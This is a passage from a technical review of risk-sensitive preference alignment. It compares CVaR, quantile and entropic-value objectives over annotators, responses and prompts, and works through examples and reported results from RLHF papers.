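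A group with no annotators has a cap of zero, so CVaR does not protect it at any α. CVaR also sets every group's cap by the same rule, so a developer who is confident about one group's share but doubtful about another's would need to set their caps separately.

Applying CVaR to individual annotators gives a guarantee for subgroups without requiring a list of them. Any subgroup that contains at least a fraction α of the population has an average reward no lower than the CVaR, because putting all the weight on that subgroup raises each member's weight by a factor of at most 1/α, the limit CVaR allows. Smaller subgroups have no such guarantee. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) similarly interprets CVaR as the worst mean loss among subgroups of a particular size.

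### The four groups at every value of α

The table gives the CVaR of the three policies. The first row coincides with maximin and the last with the average-reward objective.

| α | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 2 | 5 | Policy 3 |
| 0.12 | 3 | 5 | 5 | Policies 2 and 3 |
| 0.20 | 3.9 | 5.775 | 5 | Policy 2 |
| 0.50 | 5.96 | 7.01 | 5 | Policy 2 |
| 0.85 | 7.62 | 7.62 | 5 | Policies 1 and 2 |
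| 1.00 | 7.98 | 7.755 | 5 | Policy 1 |

CVaR selects policy 3 when α is below 0.12, policy 1 when it is above 0.85, and policy 2 in between. The wide middle range helps a developer who cannot say whether α should be 0.2 or 0.5, since both values select policy 2. The range is wide partly because there are only three policies to choose from. If the policies varied continuously, the best one would usually change with α.

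Policy 2 is the best choice at α = 0.2 even though the worst-off group, D, receives only 2 under it. D makes up 3 of the 20 percentage points in the tail, and compared with policy 3, the gains to B and C outweigh the loss to D. This won't be acceptable to people who think fairness requires a minimum for every group, but it is reasonable for a developer who is merely unsure of the groups' shares, because the choice would be wrong only if D were much more common than the data suggest.

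The objective is also unaffected by changes in reward that stay above the threshold. If policy 2 gave group A 7.5 instead of 8.5, its CVaR at α = 0.2 would still be 5.775, but its average reward would fall by 0.6. CVaR alone would rank the two versions equally. A simple remedy is to maximise a weighted combination of the average and the CVaR, which keeps some weight on every group. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) describes such a combination for classifier errors, referring to CVaR as average value-at-risk.

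CVaR compares reward levels between groups, so it needs the same zero-point convention as maximin, but it is less sensitive to that convention. Adding c to all of one group's rewards can raise the CVaR by at most c·p_g/α. Adding 6 to group D's rewards, which changed maximin's choice, changes the CVaR values at α = 0.2 to 4.8, 6.6 and 5, so policy 2 still has the highest value. At α = 0.05, the same shift changes the choice from policy 3 to policy 2.

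### The origin in fair classification

The use of CVaR across groups of people goes back at least to *Fairness risk measures* (Williamson and Menon, 2019), a paper about classifiers, such as models that predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. The paper defines a classifier as perfectly fair if its average loss is the same for every group. To trade departures from this ideal against overall accuracy, it replaces the average of the group losses with a risk measure.

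They list seven conditions that a suitable measure should meet. The first five define a coherent risk measure. The sixth, aversity, requires unequal losses to have a worse score than their average. The seventh, law invariance, requires the score to depend only on the sizes of the groups and their losses, not on which group is which. CVaR meets all seven. It equals the average loss plus the amount by which the average loss in the worst-off tail exceeds it, so minimising CVaR penalises both a high average loss and a large gap. In the four-group example at α = 0.2, the tail's average reward is 4.08 below the overall average under policy 1 and 1.98 below it under policy 2. Policy 2 has an overall average reward 0.225 lower than policy 1, but its gap is 2.10 smaller.

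Williamson and Menon tie the two ends of the scale to two philosophers of justice. Maximin is the principle of John Rawls, and the average over equally weighted groups is that of John Harsanyi, who asked what an impartial observer would choose. (Their α counts from the other end, so their 0.9 is 0.1 here. Their formula for equal-sized groups also averages over nα groups, where their own definition implies n(1 − α).)

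Their experiments used linear classifiers on an artificial dataset and on census income data, with gender as the sensitive feature. Over 100 random splits of the data, a smaller tail generally led to lower accuracy and a smaller gap between the groups' true positive rates. The results roughly matched those of an existing method for fair classification. However, the main tests had only two groups, and the training objective weights groups equally. Every tail of one half or less is then maximin, by the argument about the smallest share, so five of the nine settings they tried should be the same objective. The tests therefore provide little evidence about CVaR with many groups of unequal size, which is the case that matters for annotators.

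Later work on fairness has used the measure to audit models. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) applies CVaR to the gap between each group's performance and a reference. This test is more lenient than one based on the largest gap, which may occur in a very rare group. In *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications*, Deng, Zollo and colleagues (2023) show how to compute upper bounds on such measures from held-out data without assuming a shape for the loss distribution. A language model developer could use either approach to check a policy trained with another objective.

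### Choosing by a low quantile

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), an early use of tail risk in preference training, does not require knowing who made each choice. It studies hidden context, meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. It proves that a standard reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of beating a randomly chosen alternative. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average reward.

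Their own method has the reward model output a distribution of scores for each response. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and its loss when annotators prefer response a to response b is

−log Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version, the categorical one, predicts probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores. Responses on which annotators disagree should receive wide distributions. A cautious developer can then rank responses by a low quantile of the distribution instead of its mean, and Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 0.01-quantile, the score that the response exceeds with a probability of 99%.

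Unlike CVaR, a quantile ignores how bad the outcomes beyond it are. For normal distributions, both have the form μ − kσ and differ only in k. The 0.01-quantile has k = 2.33, and CVaR has the same k when α is about 0.026, so the two then rank responses identically.

The experiment concerned jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The standard could be inferred from the original prompts, so Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of this data by the opposite standard. They trained reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and tested them on 187 pairs of responses, each with one safe and one jailbroken. The jailbreak rate is the percentage of these pairs in which the model scored the jailbroken response higher.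 Helpfulness accuracy is the percentage of ordinary comparisons in which the model agreed with human annotators about which response was more helpful.

| Reward model | Labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal, by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
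| Normal, by 0.01-quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, by 0.01-quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking by the low quantile cut the categorical model's jailbreak rate by more than half and left its helpfulness accuracy unchanged. The improvement over the standard model is smaller, because both distributional models did worse than the standard one when ranked by their means. The standard model preferred the jailbroken response in 47 of the 187 pairs, the cautious normal model in 38 and the cautious categorical model in 25. The normal model's improvement of 9 pairs could easily be due to chance, though the categorical model's improvement of 22 is less likely to be. Both cautious models were about 2 points less accurate on helpfulness than the standard model.

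The experiment tested only reward models, not a policy trained against the low quantile. A policy optimised against that quantile might find responses on which the reward model underestimates disagreement. The hidden context was the labelling standard rather than the person, and this setup favours the cautious low-quantile objective because one of the two standards was designed to detect the failure that the test measured.

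Applied to people, the method would differ from CVaR over users because it predicts how much annotators disagree about each response but not which annotators are dissatisfied. If half of the annotators dislike each of two responses, the predicted distributions are the same whether the same half dislikes both or a different half dislikes each. But some users do badly overall only when the same half dislikes both.

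Being cautious when users disagree can also hurt a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 point if the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning it raises the average reward by 1.2. If both groups' rewards are zero without the information, mentioning the grant gives the worst-off 20% a reward of −1, so CVaR at α = 0.2 is higher if the chatbot leaves it out. If low-income students' reward is instead zero when they have the information, leaving it out gives them −10, and CVaR is higher if the chatbot mentions the grant. Users' preferences are the same in both cases, so the choice of zero point determines whether maximising CVaR protects the low-income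 students or the users who find the information tedious.

### Risk over annotators in preference games

A more recent formulation uses the probability of winning a comparison instead of reward levels. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) starts from Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two policies. Each policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its response to the opponent's, with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy. At the equilibrium, neither policy can improve its payoff by changing on its own.

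Horwitz and colleagues replace averages in this game with risk measures. Their general loss has a place for four of them, over prompts, over pairs of sampled responses, over the opponent's responses and over groups, and they name annotators as one possible kind of group. The paper's Appendix D formalises the group version. With CVaR over annotators and an ordinary average over the opponent's responses, the score of response y to prompt x is

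s(x, y) = CVaR_α over annotators w of P(w prefers y to the opponent's response | x)

At equilibrium, the policy's log-probabilities equal those of the reference policy plus s(x, y)/β, up to a constant for each prompt. A probability of 50% means a tie with the opponent for every annotator, so this objective has a natural zero point. It still does not measure how strongly people feel, and it requires a model of each annotator's or group's preferences.

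The score applies CVaR to each response separately, which makes it more pessimistic than CVaR over users. Suppose there are two equally common types of annotator and two responses. With the first type, response 1 beats the opponent's response 90% of the time and response 2 beats it 10% of the time. With the second type, these rates are reversed. A policy that gives each response half the time wins 50% of comparisons with both types, so its CVaR over users at α = 0.5 is 50%. But each response wins only 10% of the time with one of the types, so each scores 10%, and the policy's average score is also 10%. A bland response that wins 30% of the time with both types would rank above the mixture by the response-level score but below it by CVaR over users. Which measure is better depends on whether people care about each answer or about their experience as a whole.

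In their main experiments, Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned language models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with labels for helpfulness and harm. Most of their risk-sensitive models applied CVaR or the entropic value to the opponent's responses. Two others reweighted groups defined by harm severity, one of them by applying CVaR across the groups. None of the models used annotators as the cases. The two group-based models improved on the risk-neutral baselines for severely harmful prompts but did slightly worse overall than the models with risk over opponents.

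In the tail evaluation, a response counted as a win only if a language-model judge preferred it and it was also safer than the opponent's. On random prompts, the average win rate on the worst 12.5% of prompts was 27.1% for a risk-neutral model, 36.8% for a model trained with CVaR at α = 0.25 and 30.8% for one trained at α = 0.125, with stated errors of 9 to 12 points from 100 samples. Training at α = 0.125 thus gave a lower win rate than training at α = 0.25, even though the evaluation measured the 12.5% tail. One possible reason is that a batch contains few cases from so small a tail. On the prompts with the most severe harms, the three figures were 57.2%, 56.5% and 56.8%, so CVaR brought no improvement. The problem of small tails would also arise with annotators, since 12.5% of InstructGPT's roughly 40 annotators is about five people.

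The neutral baselines in this comparison are also labeled k = 1, which apparently means one opponent response per update. A risk measure needs several responses, so some of the gain on random prompts may come from the extra samples. The results show that CVaR can be built into language-model training without an obvious loss of quality. They don't measure how much CVaR would raise the reward of the worst-served users, because the tail consisted of opponents' responses during training and of prompts during evaluation.

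## Conditional value-at-risk over responses: risk-averse and risk-conditioned fine-tuning

Much of the work that combines CVaR with RLHF takes the tail over sampled responses rather than over people. The aim is to prevent rare toxic or dangerous outputs, which an average can hide because many good responses offset a few very bad ones. One reward model scores every response, so two users who receive the same text count as equally satisfied. This limits what the methods can do about a wrong annotator mix, but their experiments give some evidence about the drawbacks of training with CVaR.

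### Training on the worst part of each batch

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) maximise the CVaR of the return, which is the total reward of a trajectory. Trajectory is a reinforcement-learning term that here means a prompt and the response generated for it.

Each training step draws a batch of prompts, generates a response to each, scores the results with a fixed reward model and keeps only the trajectories with the lowest returns. PPO then updates the policy on those trajectories, with the usual KL penalty.

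A model trained only on its failures from the start would see few examples of success. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore start with a model already fine-tuned on positive text. They train on whole batches at first, then reduce the share of each batch they keep at a constant rate until it reaches α. In the settings they compared, reaching α took 95% of the training run. A run labelled α = 0.4 used nearly 70% of each batch on average, so its training was less cautious than the label suggests.

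The ranking pools the whole batch, so it ranks pairs of prompts and responses. A prompt that opens with an insult tends to produce a low score under any policy, so the tail is partly a tail over prompts and probably consists largely of difficult ones. DARC, a method for choosing among candidate responses, also reports a tail over prompts.

In the experiments, GPT-2 had to continue film reviews positively and continue comments and other web text without toxicity. The table shows average scores on the most negative or toxic prompts, with standard deviations over three training runs. Higher scores are better.

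| Task | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (sentiment) | −1.161 ± 0.366 | −0.440 ± 0.514 |
| Jigsaw comments (non-toxicity) | 1.693 ± 0.027 | 2.057 ± 0.058 |
| RealToxicityPrompts (non-toxicity) | 2.561 ± 0.077 | 2.834 ± 0.053 |

The two toxicity gains are much larger than the variation between runs, but the sentiment gain is less certain. A single run with the larger, 6-billion-parameter GPT-J model also improved the sentiment score, from −1.51 to −1.11.

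Chaudhary and colleagues report that their method also did better than ordinary RLHF over all prompts, which would mean that protecting the tail did not reduce average reward. Ordinary RLHF maximises KL-penalised average reward, so no other policy can beat its exact optimum on that measure. Either the ordinary run stopped short of its optimum, or the risk-averse policy moved further from the reference model. Some evidence supports the second explanation, and protecting the tail seems to have reduced fluency instead of reward. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a fixed set of human-written text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 on the reviews. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the reward over 5,000 test prompts from 1.57 to 1.76 but also raised perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

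### A risk level chosen after training

Risk-averse RLHF needs a new training run for every α. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one policy that takes α as an input, so that a designer or user can choose the level of caution for each request. They also rank responses separately for each prompt. Write G for the KL-penalised reward of a single response:

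G(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x, α) / π_ref(y | x) )

Training maximises the average, over prompts and risk levels, of CVaR_α(G), where the cases are the policy's possible responses to one prompt. It uses the threshold form of CVaR, but the threshold now depends on the prompt and on α, and a small neural network predicts it. One round works as follows:

1. Draw 8 prompts and give each a risk level from the list 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.
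2. Generate 32 responses to each prompt at its risk level and compute G for each response.
3. Adjust the predicted threshold by the same rule as for CVaR over users, and update the policy with PPO.

The policy adjusts to the risk level α through five small sets of extra weights in its attention layers. A second network mixes these sets in proportions that depend on α. This adds about 1% to the parameter count of Pythia-70M, an open model with 70 million parameters. Stating α in the prompt instead worked less well.

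Liu and colleagues tested Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B on film reviews, toxicity and a safety dataset covering 19 categories of harm. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only on the safety dataset. For each test prompt, they sampled 64 responses and averaged the scores of the lowest 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. The 80% setting is closest to an average reward. The table gives results for Pythia-70M, with the risk-conditioned policy set to the same α as the test. Review scores are probabilities of positive sentiment, toxicity scores are negated probabilities of toxicity, and safety scores are negated costs from a learned model.

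| Policy | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% | Toxicity, worst 20% | Toxicity, worst 80% | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse RLHF, α = 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.79 | −0.105 | −0.086 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, α = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.84 | −0.174 | −0.083 | 5.75 | 9.10 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, α = 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.89 | −0.292 | −0.094 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Risk-conditioned | 0.67 | 0.90 | −0.105 | −0.083 | 8.54 | 9.19 |

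At face value, training at α = 0.1 instead of 0.9 raised the review score by 0.37 in the worst 20% and lowered it by 0.10 in the worst 80%. On toxicity and safety, the α = 0.1 policy was better on both measures. The single risk-conditioned policy matched or slightly beat the best of the fixed policies shown here.

However, some of these figures cannot be right as described. On the reviews, the policy trained at α = 0.9 averaged 0.69 over the worst 60% of responses, which is 39 of the 64, and 0.89 over the worst 80%, which is 52. The 13 responses in between would need an average score of 4 × 0.89 − 3 × 0.69 = 1.49, but the scores are probabilities and cannot exceed 1. The scores for different models also differ by nearly constant amounts. Liu and colleagues report 60 scores for the fixed policies with each Pythia model, and every score for the larger model is higher than its counterpart by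 exactly 0.01 on reviews, 0.005 on toxicity and 0.05 on safety. The 20 safety scores for Llama are all 0.11 or 0.12 above those for Pythia-70M. Separate training runs would not normally differ so uniformly, so there may be an error in how the results were compiled. The code is public, but until someone reproduces the scores, they are weak evidence about what is lost by using CVaR.

### Why the risk level should not matter at the optimum

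There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that α controls what it appears to. The average of the worst responses cannot exceed the average of all of them, so CVaR_α(G) is at most the average of G. That average is the ordinary RLHF objective for the prompt, and its highest possible value is β log Z(x), which the standard solution π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x) attains. Putting this solution into the definition of G gives

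G(x, y) = r(x, y) − β( r(x, y)/β − log Z(x) ) = β log Z(x)

This value is the same for every response, because the solution gives high-reward responses more probability and the KL penalty then exactly cancels their advantage. Since G does not vary, its distribution has no tail, and the ordinary RLHF policy has a CVaR of β log Z(x) at every α, which is higher than any other policy can achieve.

A flexible enough model, trained to the optimum, would therefore behave the same way at every risk setting. Any differences between risk levels must come from limited capacity, incomplete training or errors in estimating the gradient. These differences can still be useful, just as Ramesh and colleagues' worst-group training can help real models even where the ideal solution does not change. But they make it hard for a designer to predict how α = 0.2 will affect a new model.

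Moving the KL penalty outside the CVaR would give α a real effect. For a fixed threshold t, the solution would be proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(−(t − r(x, y))₊/(αβ)). A smaller α would suppress responses below the threshold more strongly, while responses above it would keep their relative probabilities from the reference model. The CVaR over users described earlier already has its penalty outside.

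### The same answer for everyone

Even a response-level objective that worked perfectly would not protect a minority of users. Suppose 90% of users value answer A at 8 and answer B at 6, while the other 10% value A at 0 and B at 6. A reward model that recovered the population average would score A at 7.2 and B at 6. The table compares three policies, with no KL penalty.

| Policy | Average reward | Worst 10% of responses | Worst 10% of users |
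|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0 |
| A or B with equal chance | 6.6 | 6 | 3 |
| Always B | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A policy that always gives answer A has no response-level risk, since every response scores 7.2. CVaR over responses therefore ranks it first at every α, even though the same 10% of users get no value from it every time. CVaR over users at α = 0.1 ranks the policies in the opposite order. Sampling more responses would not reveal the problem, because the reward model lost the information that some people dislike A when it averaged users' preferences.

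CVaR over users can miss failures too. If 1% of responses score −100 and the rest score 8, and the bad responses fall on everyone equally often, each regular user averages 6.92. CVaR over users is therefore also 6.92, even though the bad responses might contain dangerous medical advice. Response-level CVaR at α = 0.01 is −100. A developer who worries about both rare disasters and neglected groups needs to measure CVaR over both responses and users.

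The experiments on risk-averse and risk-conditioned fine-tuning measured only the first kind of failure. Their scores came from fixed classifiers or learned cost models, which apply one standard to everyone. Less toxic output presumably benefits most users, perhaps especially those whom toxic text targets, but we cannot tell from these results whether any group's satisfaction rose or fell.

### A distribution of rewards from scarce comparisons

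Giving each response a distribution of rewards might seem to restore the missing information about people. *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) learns such a distribution from a fixed set of comparisons between trajectories, then trains a policy to maximise the CVaR of its total reward.

A trajectory's reward is its log odds of beating an average trajectory, so a reward of 0 means a 50% chance. A Beta distribution represents the uncertainty about this chance, and its two parameters act as counts of wins and losses. A neural network predicts these counts, and an iterative formula combines them with the observed comparisons to find the most probable reward. A second network learns a mean and standard deviation for the reward at each step of a trajectory. The policy is then trained on the lower tail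 of the total reward, which represents the worst of an episode's possible outcomes.

In an earlier workshop version, *Uncertainty-aware Preference Alignment in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2024) attributed the uncertainty to annotators' diverse backgrounds. The later paper attributes it to a lack of comparisons, and contrasts this with the hidden context that Siththaranjan and colleagues study. The mathematics supports the later reading, because the uncertainty can be much larger for a trajectory that annotators agree on than for one that divides them. Starting from a uniform prior, a trajectory that wins all of its 4 comparisons has an estimated 83% chance of winning, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. One that wins 50 of 100, because half of the annotators love it and half hate it, has an estimated chance of 50%, with a standard deviation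 of 5 points.

The final reward distribution may not measure even the lack of data. The training loss is the squared difference between a sampled reward and its value after the iterative update. If the update always reaches the single most probable reward, the loss is smallest when the samples have no spread. The remaining spread may depend on dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) or on when training stops. In a small grid world, however, Xu and colleagues found wider distributions in regions with noisy movement, where individual trajectories had fewer comparisons.

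Their robot simulations give a cleaner measure of the loss in average reward, because they include a version of the method that maximises the mean instead of the CVaR. In the Ant task, using CVaR lowered the average reward by 128 points, or 7%, and raised the average of the worst 10% of episodes by 420. In the Swimmer task, it lowered the average by 338 points, or 13%, and raised the average of the worst 10% by 572. The time spent in hazardous regions fell by about half or more in both tasks. These losses came from avoiding physical hazards, with preferences generated from the true rewards and the hazards, so they may be a poor guide to the loss from serving a wider range of people.

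Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3-8B on a safety dataset. With GPT-4o as the judge, their method did better on 280 test prompts than both ordinary RLHF and the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues. The labels in this test all put safety first, so it did not involve the conflicting standards that Siththaranjan's method was designed for.

Scarce data also does more harm as α falls. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies CVaR over trajectories when an adversary may flip up to C preference labels. CVaR can multiply the weight of a tail trajectory by 1/α, so errors in its reward matter more. In the paper's bound on the total loss from learning, the part due to flipped labels grows as C/α and the part due to ordinary sampling noise grows as 1/√α. Moving from the average (α = 1) to α = 0.1 multiplies the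 first by 10 and the second by about 3.2. The paper's model assumes one true reward for everyone, so it cannot represent honest disagreement between annotators.

Caution about scarce data could even work against a minority. A group that supplies 3% of the comparisons may be the only one to compare certain responses, such as answers in its own dialect or about its religious practice. Those responses would have wide reward distributions because few people had judged them, even if everyone in the group liked them. A policy trained to maximise the lower tail of the reward distribution would tend to avoid them in favour of responses that the majority had compared many times.

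## A KL uncertainty set around the raters: response selection in DARC

CVaR caps the factor by which the opponent can multiply each group's share. Another approach lets the opponent choose any mix but penalizes its KL divergence from the annotator mix. The worst case is then the entropic value, a smooth compromise between the average and the minimum. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this value to choose among responses that a model has already generated, so it needs no retraining. In *DARC*, the cases are the raters of a single response.

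### From a KL penalty to the entropic value

The opponent picks the mix q that minimises

Σ_g q_g u_g + (1/λ) D_KL(q ‖ p)

where λ is the designer's risk aversion. A larger λ makes it cheaper for the opponent to move away from p. The solution takes three steps:

1. Write the divergence as Σ_g q_g log(q_g/p_g) and each reward u_g as −(1/λ) log exp(−λu_g). The two sums combine into (1/λ) Σ_g q_g log( q_g / (p_g exp(−λu_g)) ).
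2. Let Z = Σ_g p_g exp(−λu_g), and define a mix q* by q*_g = p_g exp(−λu_g)/Z. The expression becomes (1/λ) D_KL(q ‖ q*) − (1/λ) log Z.
3. Only the first term depends on q. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the opponent chooses q*.

Since Z is the average of exp(−λR) under the nominal mix, the worst case is

V_λ = −(1/λ) log E[exp(−λR)]

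which is the entropic value. The worst-case mix gives each group, or each rater, a weight proportional to p·exp(−λR). At λ = 1, a reward one point lower multiplies the weight by about 2.7. The exact solution of the RLHF objective has the same form with the sign reversed, because there the policy shifts probability towards high rewards. A developer could train on the entropic value by recomputing these weights at every step and updating the policy on the weighted rewards. KLDPO, a robust version of DPO, gives similar weights to the losses on individual comparisons.

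As λ approaches 0, any departure from p becomes too expensive and V_λ approaches the average. For large λ, write u_min for the reward of the worst-off group and p_min for that group's share. Z is at least p_min·exp(−λu_min) and at most exp(−λu_min), so

u_min ≤ V_λ ≤ u_min + log(1/p_min)/λ

and V_λ approaches the minimum as λ grows. The last term is the charge for moving the whole population into the worst-off group. It is 3.5/λ for a group with 3% of the annotators and 6.9/λ for one with 0.1%. A tiny group can therefore still dominate the objective if its reward is low enough, which CVaR's cap prevents. As with CVaR, a group with no annotators gets no weight, because the divergence would be infinite.

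Multiplying all rewards by 10 changes the ranking of policies in the same way as multiplying λ by 10, so a value such as λ = 1 can be interpreted only after the designer fixes the reward scale. The entropic value is a convex risk measure, and Horwitz and colleagues base their preference games on this class of measures.

### The four groups at three levels of risk aversion

The table gives the entropic values of the three policies from the earlier example. The last column shows the weight of group D (3% of the annotators) in the worst-case mix for policy 2.

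| λ | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Weight of D under policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.79 | 7.71 | 5 | 4% |
| 1 | 3.42 | 5.38 | 5 | 88% |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.75 | 5 | 99.8% |

Policy 1 has the highest value at λ = 0.05, policy 2 at λ = 1 and policy 3 at λ = 2. The choice changes at λ ≈ 0.077 and λ ≈ 1.15. At λ = 0.05, the worst-case mix for policy 1 is 54% A, 27% B, 15% C and 4% D, which is still close to the annotator mix. At λ = 1, the worst-case mix for policy 2 gives D 29 times its original share, whereas CVaR at α = 0.2 allows at most 5 times. The choice also depends on the zero point of the rewards. At λ = 2, adding 6 to all of D's rewards changes the choice from policy 3 to policy 2, as it does under maximin.

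Policy 2's value of 5.38 at λ = 1 combines an average reward of 2.6 under the worst-case mix with a penalty term of 2.8. The average reward under any mix q is at least V_λ − D_KL(q ‖ p)/λ, so the value V_λ gives a guarantee that weakens as q moves further from p.

### Penalties on variance and on standard deviation

For small λ, expanding the logarithm gives

V_λ ≈ mean − (λ/2) · variance

The rewards have a variance of 7.24 under policy 1 and 1.71 under policy 2. At λ = 0.05 the approximation gives 7.80 and 7.71, close to the exact values. At λ = 2 it gives policy 2 a value of 6.04 instead of 3.75, which wrongly ranks policy 2 above policy 3. The variance understates the effect of a small group with a very low reward.

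A designer may prefer to fix the radius ρ of the uncertainty set instead of λ. The worst case over all mixes with D_KL(q ‖ p) ≤ ρ is the maximum of V_λ − ρ/λ over λ. Substituting the approximation for V_λ and maximising gives λ ≈ √(2ρ)/s, where s is the standard deviation of the rewards, and a worst case of about mean − √(2ρ)·s. Fixing λ therefore penalises the variance, while fixing ρ penalises the standard deviation. The two can rank policies differently, because the λ that matches a given ρ depends on s, which varies between policies.

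Replacing the KL divergence with the χ² divergence, Σ_g (q_g − p_g)²/p_g, makes the standard-deviation form exact for a range of radii. Write q_g = p_g(1 + h_g), so that h has a mean of zero and a mean square of at most ρ under p. The change in average reward is then the average of h_g(u_g − mean), and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality this is at least −√ρ·s. The opponent reaches the bound with h_g = −√ρ(u_g − mean)/s, so the worst case is

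mean − √ρ · s

as long as no weight is negative. With √ρ = 0.5, the three policies score 6.63, 7.10 and 5, so policy 2 is best.

A weight becomes negative when a group's reward is more than s/√ρ above the mean. The formula then overstates the danger, and its score can fall when a reward rises. With √ρ = 2, raising group A's reward from 10 to 11 lowers policy 1's score from 2.60 to 2.29, although nobody is worse off. The entropic value never falls when a reward rises, because its weights are always positive.

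Zou and colleagues also derive the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation as a lower confidence bound on a response's mean rating. A small sample gives a less precise estimate of the mean when ratings vary widely. Here the multiple shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of raters, so the penalty approaches zero as raters are added. A designer who dislikes disagreement itself would want to keep the penalty. The bound is also very loose for small samples. With five raters, five candidate responses and 95% confidence, the constants in the proof give another term that subtracts about 31 points on a 10-point scale, in addition to the standard deviation penalty. This term is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking, but it makes the bound uninformative at that sample size.

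### Three rules for choosing a response

DARC starts with a fixed set of K candidate responses to a prompt. Each candidate has n scores, ideally from n different raters, and the nominal mix gives every score a weight of 1/n. (The paper writes β for λ.) The usual method, best-of-K, returns the candidate with the highest mean score. DARC has three main alternatives:

- The entropic rule returns the candidate with the highest V_λ.
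- DARC-τ puts a cap τ on the risk premium, which is the mean minus V_λ. It discards candidates above the cap and applies the entropic rule to the rest, or to all of them if none qualifies.
- DARC-ε takes every candidate whose V_λ is within ε of the highest and returns the one whose scores have the smallest standard deviation.

One example prompt in the paper is whether the ATF, the US firearms regulator, violates the people's rights. The best-of-K response argued that the agency was unconstitutional, and five raters gave it 9, 1, 6, 5 and 4. The DARC-ε response described the legal position neutrally and received 7, 8, 8, 6 and 7. The means are 5.0 and 7.2 (the paper prints 7.6 for the second). At λ = 1, the entropic values are 2.54 and 6.91. For the first response, the worst-case mix puts 93% of the weight on the rater who gave it a 1.

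In the experiments, λ is 1, ε is 0.25 and τ is the 25th percentile of the risk premiums among each prompt's candidates. Because τ is relative to those candidates rather than fixed, the cap always admits about a quarter of them, even if all of them are divisive.

All three rules evaluate each response separately, so, like Siththaranjan and colleagues' low-quantile rule, they don't account for whether the same people are dissatisfied every time. They also select only from responses the model has generated, so they can't help a group whose preferred answers are missing from the candidates.

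A deployed system rarely has several human ratings for each candidate, so Zou and colleagues use a substitute. Another model rewords each response about eight times without changing its meaning, and a reward model scores every version. This adds about 2% to the time needed to generate and score the candidates. They can also combine several reward models by applying the entropic formula again across the models. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) uses the same formula during training to combine scores for different objectives, such as accuracy and completeness, instead of scores from different people. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical answers, its 14-billion-parameter model averaged 0.254 at its best checkpoint over five training runs, compared with 0.207 for a method that averages the scores.

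### The human study

Five human raters scored each selected response from 0 to 10 without knowing which method had chosen it. The table shows the mean score, the average standard deviation across raters and the mean score on the worst 10% of prompts. Best-of-Poisson, a rival method, returns the highest-scoring candidate from a random subset.

| Rule | Mean | Standard deviation | Worst 10% of prompts |
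|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 |
| Best-of-Poisson | 7.79 | 0.63 | 7.12 |
| Entropic | 7.84 | 0.60 | 7.36 |
| DARC-τ | 7.83 | 0.58 | 7.46 |
| DARC-ε | 8.08 | 0.55 | 7.62 |

DARC-ε raised the mean from 7.56 to 8.08 and the score on the worst 10% of prompts from 6.73 to 7.62. The second measure is CVaR over prompts, not over users. It averages the five ratings for each response before ranking the prompts, so a response with ratings of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 0 counts as an 8 and would not be in the tail. The narrower spread between raters is more informative about the people who liked a response least. If ratings are roughly normal, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest rating would have risen from about 6.8 to 7.4, mostly because the mean rose.

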